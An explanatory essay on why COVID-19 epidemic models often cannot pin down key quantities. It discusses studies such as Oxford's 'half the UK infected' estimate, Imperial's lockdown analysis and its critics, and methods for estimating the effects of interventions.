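An SIR model with this contact rate produces β(t)S(t)I(t) = c(t)/α new infections a day. A share α of them is reported, so the model's reported cases equal c(t) exactly. The only condition is that some people remain susceptible throughout, since otherwise the last step would require dividing by zero.

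Suppose a town of 100,000 has had 1,000 confirmed cases, and Rt has fallen from 2.4 to 0.8. All four histories in this table reproduce its case curve perfectly:

| Ascertainment rate | Share of town infected so far | Contact rate now, compared with normal | Rt if contacts return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 63% lower | 2.2 |
| 2% | 50% | 33% lower | 1.2 |
| 1.5% | 67% | the same | 0.8 |
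| 1.2% | 83% | twice as high | 0.4 |

Rt is 0.8 today in every row because α cancels out of the calculation. A modeller who knows the recovery rate can therefore estimate Rt from cases if the ascertainment rate is steady, but can't tell how much of the fall in Rt came from immunity. In the first row, reopening the town would start a large second wave. In the third, people are already meeting as much as usual and the epidemic is dying out anyway. A modeller would reject the last row because people are unlikely to double their contacts during an epidemic, but that judgement comes from knowledge of behaviour, not from the case curve.

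Data on deaths have the same limitation. Fiacchini and Alamir (2020), in *The Ockham's razor applied to COVID-19 model fitting French data*, fitted a very simple model to estimated COVID-19 deaths in the 13 regions of mainland France between 17 March and 28 April. In each region, the growth rate of daily deaths started at its own value, 32% a day around Paris, and moved towards a decline of about 9% a day. Two parameters shared by all the regions controlled this change. The model fitted the data closely, but Fiacchini and Alamir acknowledge that it cannot determine how many people were infected, since that depends on the unknown death rate. They also saw no way to forecast with it, because they could not tell how the growth rate would change after the lockdown.

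### The Oxford study of March 2020

On 24 March 2020 the *Financial Times* ran the headline "Coronavirus may have infected half of UK population", and the *Daily Mail*, the *Sun* and others soon repeated the claim, according to Live Science's *Has half the UK already caught COVID-19?* (2020). The claim came from an unpublished University of Oxford study, *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread highlight the immediate need for large-scale serological surveys* (Lourenço, Paton and colleagues, 2020). The study fitted an SIR model to the first 15 days of deaths in the UK and in Italy, before restrictions could have affected them. The UK data included only 144 deaths.

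Their formula for total deaths on day t was:

deaths(t) = N × ρ × θ × z(t − ψ)

Here N is the population, z is the share infected so far, and ψ is the delay from infection to death, about 17 days. The parameter ρ is the share of people vulnerable to severe disease, and θ is their risk of dying from it, about 14%. If ρ is ten times smaller, z has to be ten times larger to give the same number of deaths. An earlier arrival would have given the virus time to cause those extra infections, and the arrival date was also unknown.

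The infection fatality rate in this model is ρ × θ, so each choice of ρ amounts to an assumption about how deadly the virus is:

| Assumed share at risk (ρ) | Implied IFR | Share of the UK infected by 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | about 5% |
| 1% | 0.14% | 36% (R0 of 2.25) or 40% (R0 of 2.75) |
| 0.1% | 0.014% | 68% |

In *Has over half of the UK already been exposed to COVID-19?* (2020), a bulletin from a group of actuaries, McDonald read the 5% figure from the study's chart. Simon Gubbins of the Pirbright Institute described the central problem to the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science. He said the share at risk "cannot be estimated as part of the analysis", so the researchers had to assume it.

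The study was partly a demonstration of this point. Lourenço and colleagues wrote that they wanted to explore how sensitive the results were to ρ, and they called for urgent antibody surveys to settle the matter. But they also wrote in their summary that the epidemics had "already led to the accumulation of significant levels of herd immunity", which was true only in the scenarios with a small ρ. McDonald objected that they did not justify values of ρ as low as 1% or 0.1%, when almost half of England's over-65s had high blood pressure and nearly one in five had heart disease. Sunetra Gupta, who led the research, defended the conclusion in Eastern Eye's *Coronavirus could have already infected half of UK population, says new study*, saying that even if one person in a hundred fell seriously ill, "you still get to 35 per cent immunity". The scenario with 5% infected fitted the same deaths but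 got little attention.

Evidence against the most extreme scenario already existed. With an IFR of 0.014%, the UK could have had at most about 9,400 deaths even if everyone caught the virus, and it passed that number in April. Tim Colbourn of University College London pointed out, in comments reported by Live Science, that more than one in every 1,000 people in the Italian region of Lombardy had already been hospitalised. Neil Ferguson of Imperial told a parliamentary committee that swab tests of whole Italian villages also pointed to far fewer infections than that scenario implied.

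Death counts alone could not rule out the middle scenario that spring, because its IFR of 0.14% allows up to 94,000 British deaths, but antibody surveys could. Spain's survey found antibodies in about 5% of people after a severe first wave, which implied an IFR of roughly 0.8% to 1.1%, about six to eight times the scenario's value. In England, an official survey estimated that one person in three had been infected or vaccinated by March 2021, according to *Population (Antibody) Testing for COVID-19* (2021). That is less than the 36% already infected a year earlier in the middle scenario, before any vaccine existed. Antibodies fade in some people, but Spain ran its survey within weeks of the first wave, too soon for fading to explain most of the difference.

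### Dating Spain's peak

In late March 2020 the number of active cases in Spain was still rising, but more slowly. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a modeller could have used this slowdown to predict the peak.

One extension of the SIR model adds a group of confined people. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, for example to do essential work. The share of them who are out eventually settles at p/(p + q), so each case then infects R0 × p/(p + q) others. With an R0 of 3, the epidemic peaks if 30% of people are out, because each case infects only 0.9 others. If 40% are out, each case infects 1.2 others and the epidemic resumes exponential growth at a slower rate. The curve bends in both cases while people are still entering confinement, so a bend does not show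 that a peak is coming.

The model closely matched Spain's data up to 29 March, but only 26% of the fits included a peak caused by the lockdown. In the other 74%, the lockdown slowed the epidemic without stopping it. The 95% range ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The actual peak came around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks from 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the peak doesn't show that 26% was too low.

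Forecasts made after the peak were not much better at predicting when the epidemic would end. Using data up to 9 May, Castro and colleagues estimated when active cases would fall below 1,000. The plausible dates covered about three months, centred on the end of October.

They then repeated the exercise on simulated data with no reporting errors. In the simulated epidemic, confinement was too weak to cause a peak, but the method still gave a 3% chance of one, and the possible curves spread out quickly after the last data point. The fitting method allowed for small errors, and its formula only approximated the equations that had produced the data. The test therefore shows that even small errors can spoil a forecast of the peak. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

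The preprint *Predictability* (2020) gives the rates for this simulation, fitted to data from Spain, as a β of 0.425 and a removal rate of 0.021 a day. These imply an R0 of about 20, roughly three times the highest early estimates for COVID-19. The removal rate is so low because it came from official counts of recoveries and deaths, which lag far behind the end of infectiousness. Castro and colleagues accept that such fitted values need not match the biological ones. Their argument that a bend is ambiguous still holds, because it depends only on the threshold, but the 26% depends on this model and data.

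The preprint also discusses S-shaped growth curves, like the one in the first IHME model. These curves, such as the logistic and the Gompertz, always level off, so once growth slows, a forecaster who uses one will always predict an end to the epidemic. They cannot represent an epidemic that slows down and then keeps growing. Their forecasts may therefore have a narrower range than the confinement model's, but only because the formula excludes one of the two outcomes.

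### Tests of other COVID-19 models

Mathematicians can check structural identifiability from a model's equations alone, before anyone collects data. *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Massonis, Banga and Villaverde, 2020) gathered 36 models from 29 articles, mostly recent. It analysed 255 versions, because identifiability depends on which quantities officials measure and which parameters can change over time. It also cites a study of the Wuhan outbreak that attributed most of the wide variation in predictions to non-identifiability.

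Even the basic SEIR model has this problem. Chen and colleagues show that if the data are the number of infectious people over time, two sets of parameters give exactly the same curve. The second set swaps the latent and infectious periods and changes the number of people susceptible at the start. For example, suppose everyone is susceptible at the start, the latent period is five days and the infectious period is three. A three-day latent period, a five-day infectious period and a population that is only 60% susceptible would give the same curve. We can rule out the second set if we know from other evidence that the virus is new and nobody is immune.

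Parameters can be much harder to determine in a larger model. Chen and colleagues also examined a model with nine parameters and separate groups for asymptomatic and hospitalised people. If deaths were the only data, a modeller could determine just one of the nine, the recovery rate of asymptomatic people.

*Interpretability of Epidemiological Models* (Deva, Shingi and colleagues, 2021) reports a structural problem in a model used to forecast cases and inform decisions on hospital capacity and policy in a large Indian city. The model could not distinguish a high fatality rate with a long delay before death from a lower rate with a shorter delay. If cases are growing by 10% a day, a 2% fatality rate with an average delay of 10 days gives the same daily deaths as a 3% rate with an average delay of 20 days. With the longer delay, today's deaths come from an earlier time, when there were fewer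 cases.

When Deva and colleagues fixed the incubation period, the infectious period and the time to death, the model became identifiable and the intervals for the other parameters narrowed. But they tested this on simulated data, with the three durations fixed at their true values. City officials would have had to use estimates from medical studies, and those estimates might have been wrong.

Even when a model passes the structural test, real data can leave important quantities undetermined. Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2020), in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, studied a model with symptomatic and asymptomatic infections in which only the symptomatic and recovered people are counted. They changed the parameters by 30% in the direction that affected the counted groups least. In the worst case, with 86% of new infections asymptomatic,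 the curves for the counted groups barely moved while those for asymptomatic and susceptible people shifted substantially. With other settings, hidden infections could be estimated even though the parameters were hard to determine. Modellers therefore need to check whether the data determine the particular quantity they report, because uncertain parameters do not always make an estimate unreliable.

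Statistical growth curves do better on these tests. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues, 2025) proves that five common curves, including the logistic and Gompertz types, are structurally identifiable from counts of new cases. It also concludes that the curves tested on noisy data were practically identifiable, but warns that accuracy depends on data quality and that the study used only three outbreaks.

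The practical result is less convincing than the proof. Most of the tests used mpox data that included the peak and the decline, whereas IHME had to fit most American states before their peaks. The reported errors are also implausibly small. For the COVID-19 data, Liyanage and colleagues report errors below a millionth of one per cent when the counts contain 20% noise. Identifiability also does not make a model correct, because a forecaster can estimate the height and width of a bell curve precisely even if the epidemic will not follow one.

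### Remedies and what they cost

The most reliable remedy is to measure something else. Contact tracing could distinguish epidemic A from epidemic B by showing how long people stay infectious, and an antibody survey would show which row of the town's table was right. Gallo and colleagues proved that, by their measure, observing another variable or fixing a parameter from outside knowledge never makes the remaining parameters harder to estimate. But surveys take weeks and use scarce tests, and a value taken from elsewhere may be wrong. A modeller who assumed a four-day infectious period when the truth was ten days would report an R0 of 1.8 instead of 3.0. The model would fit the early data just as well, and the interval around R0 would be too narrow because it left out uncertainty about the infectious period.

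A *prior* is a less rigid way to use outside knowledge. Before fitting, the modeller states how plausible each value of a parameter is, and the data can then shift that judgement. If the data contain no information about the parameter, the final estimate will match the prior. In the Oxford study, the prior for R0 was so narrow, 2.25 with a standard deviation of 0.025, that the data on deaths could hardly have changed the estimate. Modellers can make this visible by showing the prior next to the final estimate. If the two look the same, the modellers have learned nothing about that parameter from the data.

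Modellers can also use fewer parameters. If they hold the contact rate constant, the ascertainment rate becomes identifiable again, but the model can then attribute slowdowns only to immunity. Fitted to a wave that a lockdown had stopped, it would greatly overestimate how many people had been infected. It is safer to report only the combinations of parameters that the data determine, such as the growth rate or Rt, but a government cannot judge from these alone whether it can safely reopen.

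The last option is to report every result that fits the data. Castro and colleagues recommend this, and compare it to a weather forecast that gives a probability of rain. A range of 5% to 68% infected is hard to use, and newspapers may print only the top figure. But sometimes one decision works across the whole range. Halving contacts would stop only one of the two epidemics in the first table, but a 70% cut would stop both, so a government could choose the larger cut without knowing which epidemic it had.

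### Warning signs

A reader who cannot check the mathematics can still look for signs that the data have not determined an answer:

- The modellers present a close fit as evidence for something nobody measured, such as total infections, and don't say whether other values fit as well.
- They estimate many unknowns from a single series, such as deaths.
- The headline result changes in step with one assumption, as the share infected did with ρ in the Oxford study.
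- A fitted value conflicts with what other studies have found, like an R0 of 20.
- A forecast made before the peak gives a single date for it, or a range that does not widen with time.
- The forecast changes sharply when the modellers add a few days of data.

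## Explaining why a wave fell and what restrictions contributed

In spring 2020 Rt fell below one across Europe, and infections declined. Whether governments could safely lift restrictions depended on the reason. In an SIR model, Rt is the product of three numbers:

Rt = R0 × (contacts relative to normal) × (share still susceptible)

The middle number covers everything that changes how easily the virus spreads, except immunity. It depends mostly on how often people meet, but masks, warmer weather and sick people staying at home also lower it.

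Suppose R0 is 3 and Rt has fallen to 0.7. The table compares two explanations.

| | 7% have caught the virus | 60% have caught the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts relative to normal | 25% | 58% |
| Rt if contacts return to normal | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Further share infected after a full reopening | 86% | 13% |
| Part of the fall in Rt due to immunity | 5% | 63% |

The last row uses a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of multiplied factors add up. Both columns can fit the same case counts, as the four histories of the town did in the previous section.

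Antibody surveys supported the first column, finding that about 5% of people in Spain had been infected. *Impact of Lockdown on the Epidemic Dynamics of COVID-19 in France* (Roques, Klein and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 3.7% of the French population would have been infected by early May, excluding people who had recovered before 1 April. It put the reproduction number under lockdown at 0.47, a seventh of its earlier value.

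Accounting for differences between people gives immunity a somewhat larger role. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) cite an immunity factor λ of 2.9 for England and Scotland. The susceptible share then enters the formula as 0.93^2.9, or 0.81. Contacts would have been at 29% of normal instead of 25%, and immunity would explain 14% of the fall instead of 5%. Changes in behaviour still explain most of the fall, but it is much harder to say how much of that change government orders caused.

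### The renewal equation and Europe's lockdowns

The best-known attempt came from Imperial College. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, analysed deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May. They calculated infections with a *renewal equation*, which gets today's infections from those of earlier days:

new infections today = S × R × (g1 × infections yesterday + g2 × infections two days ago + …)

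Here S is the share of people still susceptible and R is the reproduction number before allowing for immunity. The weights g1, g2 and so on add up to one and describe how long people take to pass on the virus. Suppose 20% of transmission happens one day after infection, 50% after two days and 30% after three. If 100 people caught the virus yesterday, 80 the day before and 60 the day before that, the weighted sum is 20 + 40 + 18 = 78. With almost everyone susceptible, 156 people catch the virus today if R is 2, and about 55 if R is 0.7.

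Flaxman and colleagues assumed an average of 6.5 days between a person being infected and infecting someone else. They converted infections into deaths using an assumed infection fatality ratio for each country and an average delay of about 23 days from infection to death. The same team later explained in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020) that, with suitable weights, the renewal equation gives the same epidemic as an SIR or SEIR model.

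The statistical part of the model is the formula for R. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, a technical description from April, give it in roughly this form:

R = R0 × exp(−α1·I1 − α2·I2 − … − α6·I6 − β·L)

Each I is 1 when a measure is in force and 0 otherwise. The measures were lockdown, school closures, bans on public events, self-isolation for the ill and encouragement of social distancing. The model also had a term for the first measure of any kind. An α of 0.5 multiplies R by 0.61. Every country shares the same α values, so data from a country that acted early inform the estimates for the others. The extra term β differs between countries. It applied to lockdown in the April version, but to whichever measure a country introduced last in the version published in *Nature* in June.

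The *Nature* paper estimated that R fell from an average of 3.8 to 0.66, a reduction of 82%, and that lockdown alone reduced it by 81% (75% to 87%). It also estimated that 3.1 million deaths (2.8 to 3.5 million) had been averted by 4 May. Both figures spread widely. *The coronavirus response*, a critique of the role of models in the pandemic, reports that the paper had 250,000 views by June 2020. It also cites a report that the Belgian state used the paper in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

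To estimate deaths averted, Flaxman and colleagues ran the model again with R held at its starting value, which gave about 3.1 million. Adding the 129,000 recorded deaths brings the total to about 3.2 million, or 0.86% of the 375 million people in the 11 countries. Their estimates imply an IFR of about 1%, so some 85% of the population would have had to catch the virus by mid-April while meeting as often as they had in February. People would surely have stayed at home before then. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged this and called the comparison "illustrative only", though they also considered the number of averted deaths plausible. They also noted that overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the death toll.

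Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary with the same title as the *Nature* paper, argued instead that the reproduction number falls anyway as susceptible people run out. It does, but the renewal equation already includes this effect through S. With 3% to 4% of people infected, it lowers transmission by only 3% to 4%.

### The measure that came last

A more damaging criticism was that the model fitted Sweden's decline only with the β term. Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, yet its deaths also peaked and fell. Its last measure in the published model was a ban on public events. Critics who reran the code in 2020 found that the ban's estimated effect was a 71% reduction in R (59% to 81%) in Sweden but less than 2% on average in the other ten countries.

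The result also depended on how the modellers defined each measure. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March. Early versions of the model dated the ban on gatherings to 12 March and later versions to 29 March, which changed which measure counted as Sweden's last. When the critics made a different Swedish measure the last one, the model attributed most of the fall in R to that measure instead.

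This suggests that the death data showed a large fall in transmission in every country at some time in March, and that the model placed most of that fall on the date of the final measure. In ten countries that measure was usually the lockdown. Flaxman and colleagues reported that lockdown's effect stayed large when they let it vary freely between countries, but that test examines only the assumption that countries share effects, and the model still allowed R to change only on the dates when a government acted.

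The critics objected to crediting one measure with slowing the virus, though they did not dispute that the measures had slowed it together. Flaxman and colleagues partly agreed, writing that the measures came too close together for their model to separate the effects of any except lockdown.

### Replacing policy dates with mobility data

Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, tested the result by changing the model. Their model 1 was the published one. In model 2, which Imperial had developed for the United States, R followed Google's data on visits to shops, workplaces and stations, with a weekly adjustment for anything the data missed. Model 3 used both mobility and policies. All three could start from the same deaths, but the first two gave very different values of R around the lockdown:

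| Country | Model 1, day before lockdown | Model 1, at lockdown | Model 2, at lockdown (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2.42 | 0.40 | 0.50 (0.27–0.79) |
| Switzerland | 2.67 | 0.55 | 0.93 (0.62–1.31) |
| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 (0.75–1.60) |
| Italy | 2.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 (0.86–1.76) |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 (1.22–2.42) |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 (3.47–6.45) |

In model 2, R was already below one at lockdown in four of the ten countries and between 1.0 and 1.3 in three more. Mobility had started to fall before lockdown in most countries, because of either earlier measures or public worry. The two models' fits to daily deaths looked about equally good, but model 2 did better on formal measures of fit. Chin and colleagues concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown were "grossly exaggerated". They also accused Imperial of selective reporting, because the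 team already had the mobility data and model 2 when it published model 1.

They have good evidence that the 81% figure is imprecise. When they added Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal, the estimate from model 1 fell to 73%, and with data up to 12 July it fell to 64%. Their evidence that lockdown did little is weaker.

First, the weekly adjustment lets R in model 2 change for any reason, so a better fit shows that R changed gradually but not why. Each adjustment also covers a whole week, so it can shift some of a lockdown's effect to the days before it. Second, model 2 was unstable too. With two more months of data, its estimate for Belgium on the day of the March lockdown fell from 4.83 to 1.43.

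Third, lockdown was not statistically significant in model 3 with data up to 5 May, but the interval for its coefficient ran from −0.23 to 4.25. With everything else at normal levels, that corresponds to anything from an 11% rise in R to a 97% cut, so the data had not settled whether lockdown reduced R. With data up to July, the interval was 0.23 to 1.43, a cut of between 11% and 61%, which excludes zero. Chin and colleagues themselves warned against drawing conclusions from model 3, because policies also affect mobility.

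In December 2020, Bhatt and colleagues examined whether policies or mobility better explained changes in R. They first estimated R in the 11 countries without using policy dates, then tested how well policies, mobility, or both could reproduce those estimates. Policies alone did almost as well as both together, while mobility alone did far worse. This seems to contradict Chin and colleagues, but the second step had no weekly adjustment to account for changes that mobility failed to explain. Lockdown again had the largest effect.

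They also estimated that lockdown lowered R by 18.3% through reduced mobility, with a 95% interval of 12.2% to 44.4% and an 89.6% probability that the effect is above zero. The interval and the probability are hard to reconcile, since an interval entirely above zero would normally imply a probability of at least 97.5%. The lower limit may be missing a minus sign.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledged that people could have changed their behaviour in ways that neither policy dates nor phone data would show. They concluded that lockdown and other measures together controlled the first wave, which is a more cautious claim than the 81% figure. The critics who had rerun the code agreed that the measures had contributed.

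Like the Oxford study, the Imperial model could not estimate the infection fatality rate from deaths. Bhatt and colleagues note that without a suitable value from other studies, the model can explain the same deaths by either herd immunity or interventions. Spain's antibody survey later supported the value Imperial had chosen.

### Infections before the British lockdown

If infections had peaked before a lockdown began, the lockdown could not have caused the peak. In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2021) estimated when infections peaked without using an epidemic model or policy dates. The method fits a smooth curve of fatal infections that reproduces the recorded deaths, given a realistic delay between infection and death. Wood found that fatal infections in the UK were falling substantially before 24 March, the first full day of lockdown.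 In Sweden they probably peaked only one or two days later than in the UK.

Wood then put the curve into a simple SEIR model and found that R was probably below one before lockdown. The Imperial renewal model gave the same result for England when R could change smoothly instead of only on policy dates. Both teams used similar delays between infection and death, so the assumption about when R could change explains most of their disagreement.

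A smooth curve cannot represent a sudden drop, so Wood tested the method on a simulated epidemic that doubled every three days until lockdown and then fell by 80% at once. The method put the peak two or three days before lockdown, when it was actually one day before. Wood then relaxed the smoothness around lockdown until the method dated the simulated peak correctly. Applied to the real deaths, this version moved the peak by only one day, still before lockdown.

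The date of the turning point is uncertain for two other reasons. Better hospital care could have lowered the IFR during the spring, which would put the turning point up to a day later. Some patients also caught the virus in hospital and died sooner after infection than others. Wood thought the share of such patients would have to be quite high to change the result. However, Wood and colleagues later cited evidence that the share of serious cases acquired in hospital peaked at around 60% in Scotland. The average share would have been lower, but this still makes the date less certain than the intervals suggest.

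Estimates from other data also disagree. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* used confirmed cases and found a reproduction number significantly above one before lockdown in 15 of 19 European countries. Germany and Denmark were already below one. The paper's smoothing could have caused errors for countries such as Austria and Switzerland, where R fell below one very soon after lockdown. Expanding testing also distorted case counts. Wood and colleagues give the example of a 2021 analysis by Liu and colleagues, in which 12 of 13 measures appeared to reduce R and contact tracing appeared to increase it, probably because tracing found more cases.

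Wood and colleagues also reject the common argument that lockdowns caused infections to fall, which rests on infections in country after country having risen until lockdown and fallen afterwards. Governments treat lockdown as a last resort, so they impose it while cases or deaths are still rising. Every wave eventually falls, so the same pattern would appear whether or not lockdown caused the fall. Since cases and deaths lag behind infections, rising deaths just before a lockdown do not show that earlier measures had failed.

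### What a lockdown adds when R is already below one

Even if infections were already falling, a lockdown could make them fall faster. Wood makes this point explicitly and estimates that R dropped further after the UK's lockdown began. A growing share of infections among key workers would explain why R later rose a little while the lockdown was still in force. Suppose that at lockdown 80 of 100 infected people stay at home and infect 0.4 others each, 20 are key workers who infect 0.9 others each, and the two groups do not mix. The average R is 0.50. The next round of infections has 32 people at home and 18 key workers, so R rises to 0.58, and in the round after that it reaches 0.68, although nobody has become less careful. A model that keeps R constant throughout a lockdown, as Imperial's did, cannot reproduce this rise.

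Johnson (2025), in *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'*, calculated how the speed of decline affected the number of deaths in England's third lockdown. Daily deaths peaked at 1,328 on 19 January 2021 and then declined by about 28% a week. England had 33,773 deaths over the next 100 days, but would have had about 65,100 if deaths had declined by only 10% a week. R is below one in both cases, so a study of only whether lockdown brought R below one would miss this difference of more than 30,000 deaths.

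Johnson chose the 10% as an illustration, since nobody knows how fast deaths would have fallen without a lockdown. Vaccines also account for some of the real decline, because the oldest and most vulnerable people received them first. The calculation does show that the benefit shrinks with time. All but about 1,700 of the 33,773 deaths came in the first 60 days. A lockdown's later weeks are roughly as burdensome as its early ones but can prevent far fewer deaths.

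### Comparing places that acted at different times

Economists usually estimate the effect of a policy by comparing places that had adopted it with places that had not. They need only a measure of how quickly cases or deaths are growing, not a renewal equation or an infection fatality rate.

Suppose cases in region A grew by 25% a day before it closed shops and by 10% a day afterwards. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full drop of 15 percentage points to the closure. But in region B, which left its shops open, growth slowed by 7 points over the same days, from 25% to 18%. If people in A would have become just as cautious without the closure, the policy caused only 8 of the 15 points. This method is called *difference-in-differences*.

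Solomon Hsiang and colleagues published a statistical analysis of this kind in *Nature* in June 2020. They collected about 1,700 local, regional and national policies in China, South Korea, Italy, Iran, France and the United States, and related them to the daily growth rate of infections in each area. They estimated that infections would have grown by about 38% a day without the policies, and concluded that the policies had prevented or delayed about 61 million confirmed cases in the six countries.

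Their regression compares each area with itself over time and with other areas, so it needs an assumption about how fast cases would have grown without any policy. They acknowledged that the estimates would be too high if people also became more careful because of news unrelated to policy. The total of 61 million depends heavily on this assumption. Cases multiply about 25-fold in ten days at 38% daily growth but about ninefold at 25%, so even modest voluntary caution would remove much of the difference.

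*Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tested three types of method on American data. Methods without an explicit comparison group tended to overestimate the effects of interventions, because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily. The difference-in-differences estimates were generally smaller than those in earlier studies, though the studies covered different places.

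*The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care* compared Denmark and Norway, which locked down in mid-March, with Sweden, which did not. Deaths and the number of patients in intensive care followed the same trend in all three countries for the first few weeks. Two to three weeks after the lockdowns began, both started to fall in Denmark and Norway relative to Sweden. That is roughly the delay expected if the lockdowns prevented infections. This divergence is better evidence for an effect of lockdown than the rise and fall in each country, because Sweden shows roughly what happened without one. But Sweden had restrictions of its own, so the comparison measures the difference between two sets of policies. It also assumes that, without lockdowns, Danes and Norwegians would have become as cautious as Swedes.

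Estimates based on differences in when governments acted can be misleading. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a rapid review of evidence from four countries, notes that policymakers introduced measures in response to case counts. If the places with the fastest growth act first, a comparison across places can make a useful policy look harmful. A useless policy can also look effective when the news that prompts a government to act frightens its citizens. The size and even the direction of the error may therefore vary between studies.

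### Separating measures that began together

When two measures start on the same day everywhere, the data show only their combined effect. Suppose that closing schools and restaurants together reduced R by 60%. Closing schools might have reduced R by 20% and closing restaurants by 50%, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The reverse is equally possible, or one measure might have done nothing. A modeller can separate the two effects only if some places adopted one measure without the other, or adopted them at different times, and if each measure worked about equally well in every place.

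Brauner and colleagues (2020), in *Science*, estimated how much each measure reduced R. Like Imperial's, their model was semi-mechanistic and went from measures to R, from R to infections, and from infections to reported cases and deaths. But they used data from 41 countries, which had introduced the measures in a wider variety of orders and combinations. Limiting gatherings to ten people reduced R by about 42%, closing schools and universities by 38%, and closing most non-essential businesses by 27%. Adding a stay-at-home order to the other measures reduced it by a further 13%.

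The last figure covers a narrower intervention than Imperial's 81% for lockdown, which usually included several of these measures. Multiplying the remaining shares of transmission gives 0.58 × 0.62 × 0.73 × 0.87, or 0.23, so the whole set of measures reduced R by 77%. Flaxman and colleagues had estimated 82% for everything together. The two models therefore give fairly similar totals but divide the reduction differently among the measures.

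That disagreement mattered to governments because a stay-at-home order is among the most burdensome measures. If the lower estimate is right, a government could have obtained most of the reduction without one. But 13% is an average for countries that mostly had other measures already in force, and a measure may have a larger effect when it is introduced first than when it is added later. Brauner and colleagues also could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because most countries closed both at nearly the same time.

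Voluntary caution is a problem for this method too. If people in most countries started to avoid each other when their governments began to act, the estimated effects of the measures include that change. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, which applied a similar approach to Europe's second wave, estimated that night-time curfews reduced transmission by 13% (6% to 20%). Its modellers repeated the analysis under 86 conditions, some of which allowed for unrecorded measures and other unobserved influences on Rt. Such tests can reveal an unstable estimate, but they are less likely to detect the effect of fear that rises and falls with the measures.

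### When behaviour responds to infection

Most of these studies treat voluntary caution as a source of error. A modeller can instead include it as part of the epidemic, by letting people reduce their contacts when they see more deaths. Here is a simple version, in which D is daily deaths per million people:

contacts relative to normal = 1 / (1 + D/10)

If people halve their contacts when the death toll, D, reaches 10 and cut them to a third when it reaches 20, then with an R0 of 3 and almost everyone susceptible, Rt equals one when D is 20. Infections grow while D is below 20 and shrink when it is higher. Because deaths follow infections by about three weeks, people react late and infections overshoot. The wave then falls without any government order and with hardly any immunity.

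This changes the estimate of what would have happened without restrictions. In the 11 European countries, 20 deaths per million a day would be 7,500 deaths a day, or about 300,000 over the 40 days before 4 May. That is more than twice the number recorded but about a tenth of the 3.2 million in Imperial's comparison. The number 10 in the formula is only an example, and a less cautious population would have more deaths, but any plausible response would keep the toll far below Imperial's figure.

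Voluntary caution also changes how to read an estimate based on Rt. Suppose the government orders people to halve their contacts, and they still add their own caution. Rt then equals one when D is 5 instead of 20. Once the epidemic settles, Rt is one with or without the order, so comparing reproduction numbers would show no effect, even though the order prevents three quarters of the deaths. Soon after the order, before people relax, Rt would be lower and the same comparison would show a large effect. Estimates for different periods can therefore disagree even if the policy works the same way throughout.

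*The lockdown effect*, which estimates what a lockdown would have done in Sweden, criticises several earlier studies for attributing any slowdown to policy while ignoring immunity and voluntary restraint.

Bagaforo and colleagues note that researchers have calibrated few behavioural epidemic models with data on what people actually did. The Belgian models that included behaviour usually did so by changing the transmission rate or the table of contacts, often using contact surveys or mobility data.

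*Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2025) used mobile-phone records of visits to restaurants, shops, schools and other places in 42 neighbourhoods. Daily visits fell by 81% between early March and 12 April 2020. The paper's SEIR model combined these visits with the crowding in each kind of place, the time people spent there and the effect of humidity on the virus.

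In the best fit, risk was proportional to crowding to the power of 0.30, so doubling the number of people per square metre increased risk by about 23%. Crowding in arts and entertainment venues fell by as much as 82%, which would reduce the risk of each visit by about 40%, in addition to the effect of fewer visits. The model reproduced the general course of the epidemic in 2020, including the fall after the spring wave. When Zhang and colleagues left out crowding and time spent, the model still fitted the spring but greatly overestimated cases in winter.

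These results support the view that changes in contact ended New York's first wave. They don't show why people changed their contacts, because a cancelled restaurant visit looks the same in the phone records whether the customer was afraid or the restaurant was closed. Behaviour also doesn't respond to infection in the model, which takes visits as given and, for forecasts, assumes they will stay as they are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for models of the feedback between behaviour and epidemics, which they say have seldom been tested on real data.

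Phone data also measure only the number of visits, which is just one part of the middle term in the formula for Rt. Masks or meeting outdoors can reduce the rest. In the summer of 2020, visits increased while cases stayed low, and the model's forecasts were too high. A version that held visits at their early June level did better in summer but worse in winter. Earlier studies had found that mobility was strongly related to the spread of the virus during lockdowns but only weakly or not at all that summer. Zhang and colleagues are also cautious about their estimate that restaurants and bars accounted for 76% of infections, since these places dominated the visit records.

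### Estimates from 2025

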